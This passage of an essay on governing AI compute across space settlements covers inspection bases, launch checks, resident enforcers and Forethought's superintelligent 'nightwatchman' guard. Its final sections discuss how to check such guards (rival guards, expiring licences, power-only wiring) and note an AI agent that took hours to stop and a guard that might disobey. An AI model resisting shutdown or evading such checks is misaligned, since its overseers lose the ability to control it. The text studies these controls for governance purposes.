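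The real belt is about 1.2 AU wide, and covering all of it within 30 days at 30 km/s takes about 42 bases in two rings. Many asteroids also have tilted orbits. Ceres rises 0.51 AU above the plane of Earth's orbit, so a base in that plane could reach it there within 30 days only from almost directly below. Covering such heights might take 100 bases. The nearest base to a given asteroid also changes over time. An asteroid at 2.5 AU overtakes a given base at 2.7 AU every 36 years, so with 17 bases on that orbit, it passes one about every two years.

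Most of the cost is propellant. A 10-tonne ship with 10 km/s of delta-v and storable propellants weighs about 230 tonnes when full. If each tonne delivered to the belt requires lifting ten tonnes to low Earth orbit, stocking one base costs $3.4 billion at today's launch price, and stocking 17 costs $58 billion. At $100 per kilogram, stocking the 17 bases would cost $3.9 billion. These figures exclude the ships, the stations and their crews.

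Planets are much easier to cover because their moons and settlements travel with them. One base in orbit around Mars would put every Martian settlement within a few days' reach, and the same is true of Jupiter. The Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases on celestial bodies, so the bases would have to be free-flying stations or civilian inspection posts. The authority would also have to inspect its own bases, since a remote station with a large power supply is a good place to hide chips.

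### Inspection before departure

While Earth is the only supplier of advanced chips, inspectors at the launch sites can stop a hidden project before it gets far enough away to delay enforcement. Suppose a project needs 35 of Nvidia's space computers, as in the earlier example, and inspectors open every cargo and have a 90 percent chance of detecting computers hidden in it. The operators have a 10 percent chance of getting all 35 through on one ship, but if they spread them over 35 ships, inspectors will almost certainly find at least one.

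If inspectors open only a random tenth of the cargoes, they still have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of the 35 separate shipments, but their chance of catching the single ship falls to 9 percent. Smugglers would therefore use one ship, and inspectors would have to open every cargo. At Starship's current limit of 145 launches a year, they would have two and a half days for each launch, but at 10,000 a year they would have to inspect 27 a day. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors look inside their military satellites, or exempt those satellites and accept the gap in inspections.

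Inspection works less well against a stolen model, which needs only one space computer and can be sent by radio. Small exemptions are risky for the same reason. If the authority exempted cargoes within Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit, three such cargoes to one asteroid would carry enough chips to run the stolen model. Inspectors would have to track the total number of chips sent to each destination.

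Once a settlement can make advanced chips, the authority needs inspectors there too.

### Postponing settlement

If nobody mined asteroids, a hidden project could not draw power from a refinery or mask its heat with that of a declared operation. Any warm object in the belt would be suspicious. A ban on settlement would therefore make enforcement much simpler for as long as the ban held.

The ban might not hold for long. *How to make the future better* warns that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. Countries that are behind also have a motive to break the ban, since according to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a weak power on Earth could overtake the leader by being first to build solar collectors around the Sun. Falling launch prices would also let more countries and companies break the ban.

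Opening the solar system gradually is easier to defend. A reader commenting on Forethought's nightwatchman proposal suggests that people expand their resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and look at what goes wrong before each new step. An authority could apply this to distance by opening the Moon first, and the asteroid belt only once bases or resident enforcers were in place there. Jupiter would stay closed for longer, since no available ship could reach it during a training run.

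Daniel Deudney, who wrote *Dark Skies*, would stop earlier. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) recounts his argument that a self-sustaining colony on Mars is the point of no return, because its culture would drift away from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did. This is too pessimistic as long as the colony still imports its chips.

### Enforcers who live at the settlement

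A *resident enforcer* is a person, machine or AI stationed at a settlement and authorized to carry out inspections and stop prohibited work there. In the first worked example, having a resident enforcer removes the 14-month flight, which cuts response time from 17 months to three. If standing orders let the enforcer switch off suspicious computers, response time could fall to hours.

Resident inspectors are also the best defense against a stolen model when the chips to run it have already left Earth. In the earlier example, installing 10,000 chips takes about two months, and an inspector who walks through the tunnel in that time can stop the project before the model runs.

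Human inspectors would depend on the people they police for air, water and food, and might come to sympathize with them or take bribes. Posting four inspectors at each of 1,000 sites would require 4,000 people, and replacements would spend more than a year in transit.

Orders can cross the solar system within hours, but the people to enforce them may need years, so a governor on Ceres could receive instructions from Earth every day and still have nobody to carry them out. The history of empires therefore offers only some reassurance about governing from afar. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. In a 19th-century empire, though, soldiers traveled about as fast as the mail.

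### The nightwatchman proposal

The most detailed plan for a resident enforcer concerns other stars. A space governance supplement to *AI 2040* briefly mentions the idea, and Forethought developed it in August 2026. The plan takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

The guard would be an artificial superintelligence, and the plan works as follows:

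1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman. Launches may have to wait until people have settled its design and rules.
2. At the destination, it stays powerful enough to defeat anyone in the colony. It watches heavy industry and any new superintelligence, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
3. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, and it stops probes that break rules against wasteful races for territory.
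4. It prevents prohibited activities: seizing others' property, destroying the universe and causing suffering on an astronomical scale. This probably requires it to audit how the colony uses its computers.
5. If people in different star systems make a contract, they can ask it to monitor and enforce the terms.
6. It might also collect taxes and pay for public goods.
7. It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

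The guard must be in place by the launch of the first probe that could win a race for territory or trigger such a disaster, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower a guard that came later. Slow probes without self-replicating machines could go unguarded, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes need a guard.

### Independent star systems

Forethought builds on Stone's argument that a civilization spread over many independent star systems will almost certainly destroy itself. Some disasters might spread without limit, such as self-replicating weapons, a hostile superintelligence, or vacuum decay (empty space collapsing into a more stable state). Even if each system has a tiny chance of causing one, the chances add up over billions of systems and years.

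Commenting on Stone's post, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple model. In each century, every planet has a 10 percent chance of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle dead planets, so for small numbers the total risk with n planets is about

0.1^n + n × 0.000001.

The risk per century is 10 percent with one planet and 1 percent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, and then rises to 63 percent with a million planets.

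Dangerous AI could make the second term much larger. If each settled world had a 1 percent chance per century of building an AI that destroyed everyone, total risk would be lowest with two worlds, at 3 percent. If enforcement cut that chance to 0.1 percent, total risk would be lowest with three worlds, at 0.4 percent. These inputs are invented, but in this example a few well-guarded worlds are safer than either one or many.

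Several commenters reject Stone's conclusion. Lukas Finnveden expects very capable AI to exist well before people settle other stars, which would leave plenty of time to find a solution, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers. Finnveden also thinks space probably favors defenders, because a distant attacker has to concentrate its energy on a tiny target that can dodge by moving unpredictably. Stone answers that people might send ships in haste, and that someone would then have to catch up with them.

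Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, objects that the risks are not independent. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, it is impossible in every star system, and adding systems creates no risk. Likewise, whether 5,000 chips are enough for a hidden project to discover a dangerous AI has the same answer on every asteroid. If there is a 70 percent chance that they are too few, the risk of such a discovery cannot exceed 30 percent, even with 1,000 sites.

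Jacob Watts proposes a less powerful guard, which would only watch for forbidden weapons and alert others. Stone doubts that help could arrive before someone used such a weapon, and that doubt is justified between stars. An alarm from the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, would take 4.2 years to reach Earth. A ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need 42 years to get there, and one as fast as New Horizons would need about 80,000. Even a ship traveling at almost the speed of light would arrive 8.5 years after the evidence left, too late to stop any but a very slow project.

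Help from Earth takes at most about three years to reach the asteroid belt by the slow route, so a guard that can only raise an alarm is enough against a ten-year research project there. A guard against a training run or a stolen model also needs the power to switch off the chips.

### What carries over to the solar system

| Part of the proposal | Settlement within reach of Earth |
|---|---|
| A guard travels with the first capable ship | Useful, but a later ship can bring one if the settlement has few chips |
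| It can defeat anyone in the colony | It only has to cut the power and keep it off until help arrives |
| No ship leaves without a copy | Carries over as an inspection at every port |
| It audits computers and heavy industry | Carries over, with computers as the priority |
| It receives new rules | Much easier, since they arrive within hours |
| It enforces contracts and collects taxes | Unnecessary, because courts and governments can do this |

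The guard also doesn't need to be as reliable within the solar system. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across the whole future to be far below one. With billions of galaxies and millions of star systems in each, that means a failure rate below one in 10^15. For 1,000 settlements around the Sun, a rate below one in 1,000 would meet the same standard, and enforcers from Earth could repair some of the failures.

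A ban on superintelligence would also forbid a superintelligent nightwatchman. In the scenario by AI Futures Project, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, so nobody could send one before then. Until the ban ends, a resident enforcer has to be a person, a simple machine or an AI that the ban permits.

### Objections to a permanent guard

One objection Forethought raises to its own proposal is that the guard could lock in bad rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change would block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would leave loopholes for rogue colonies. Forethought proposes fixing the final code only after long reflection and keeping it as small as possible. Within the solar system, lock-in is a smaller danger because Earth can correct a bad rule the same day. However, anyone who seized the transmitter could rewrite the rules for every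 settlement just as quickly, so changes should require signatures from several governments.

A flaw shared by every copy would endanger all the colonies at once. An earlier forum discussion, *Probability of s-risk*, treats uniformity as a strength because guardian AIs with identical values in every star system could work together like ants, with little need to communicate. Forethought suggests using different designs that enforce the same rules, but concedes that more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed.

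Suppose each guard design has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 5 percent chance that all the guards fail. If the settlements are split evenly among ten designs, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one design fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of the settlements. Several designs are safer within the solar system, because Earth can often deal with a few unguarded settlements but not with all of them at once. For settlements around other stars, the risk that a single rogue AI system might destroy everyone favors one very well-tested design.

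The objection that guards would reduce freedom and privacy is harder to answer. A guard might have to monitor every large industrial facility, and some people would find life under it worse even if it behaved well. Forethought replies that the guard should watch closely only for the gravest dangers and otherwise let people govern themselves. The guards could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had put galaxies out of each other's reach. Settlements around the Sun will never drift out of reach, so their guards would need a mandate with an end date.

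Forethought would not trust any current government with this power, because equipment that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It would support the guard only if the guard were guaranteed to enforce the narrow code and do nothing else. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits of this kind. If they can't, it would probably oppose the idea.

### Checking the guard

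Nobody can guarantee that the AI systems of 2026 will follow their instructions. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its own agent in September. If a superintelligent guard on an asteroid disobeyed its instructions, it would itself be a dangerous model that was already running, and no ship from Earth could stop it in time.

A guard would be safer if it were too weak to need stopping. Within the 16-chip limit, it could hold a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters, roughly a third the size of the stolen one. Its builders could wire it only to the computers' circuit breakers, so that it could never threaten the settlers' air. The settlers would have every reason to watch it closely, and they could report abuses over their own radio link to Earth, which the guard could not censor.

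Two guards from rival developers could also check each other. Suppose each misses 5 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of its inspections, and their errors are independent. If either one can alert Earth, they miss only 0.25 percent of violations but raise false alarms in almost 10 percent of inspections. If both must agree to cut the power, they wrongly shut down computers in only 0.25 percent of inspections but fail to act on almost 10 percent of violations. It would make sense to let either guard alert Earth but cut the power only when both agree. Two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add little.

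Earth could also put the guards' own chips on expiring licences and stop renewing the licences if it lost trust in the guards. The settlement would then have no guards until a ship brought new ones, which could take up to three years in the asteroid belt.

Guards this weak could not defeat a superintelligence running in the same tunnel. They would have to find the chips while the operators were still installing them, so they would need access to every room with enough power and cooling for a few dozen chips.
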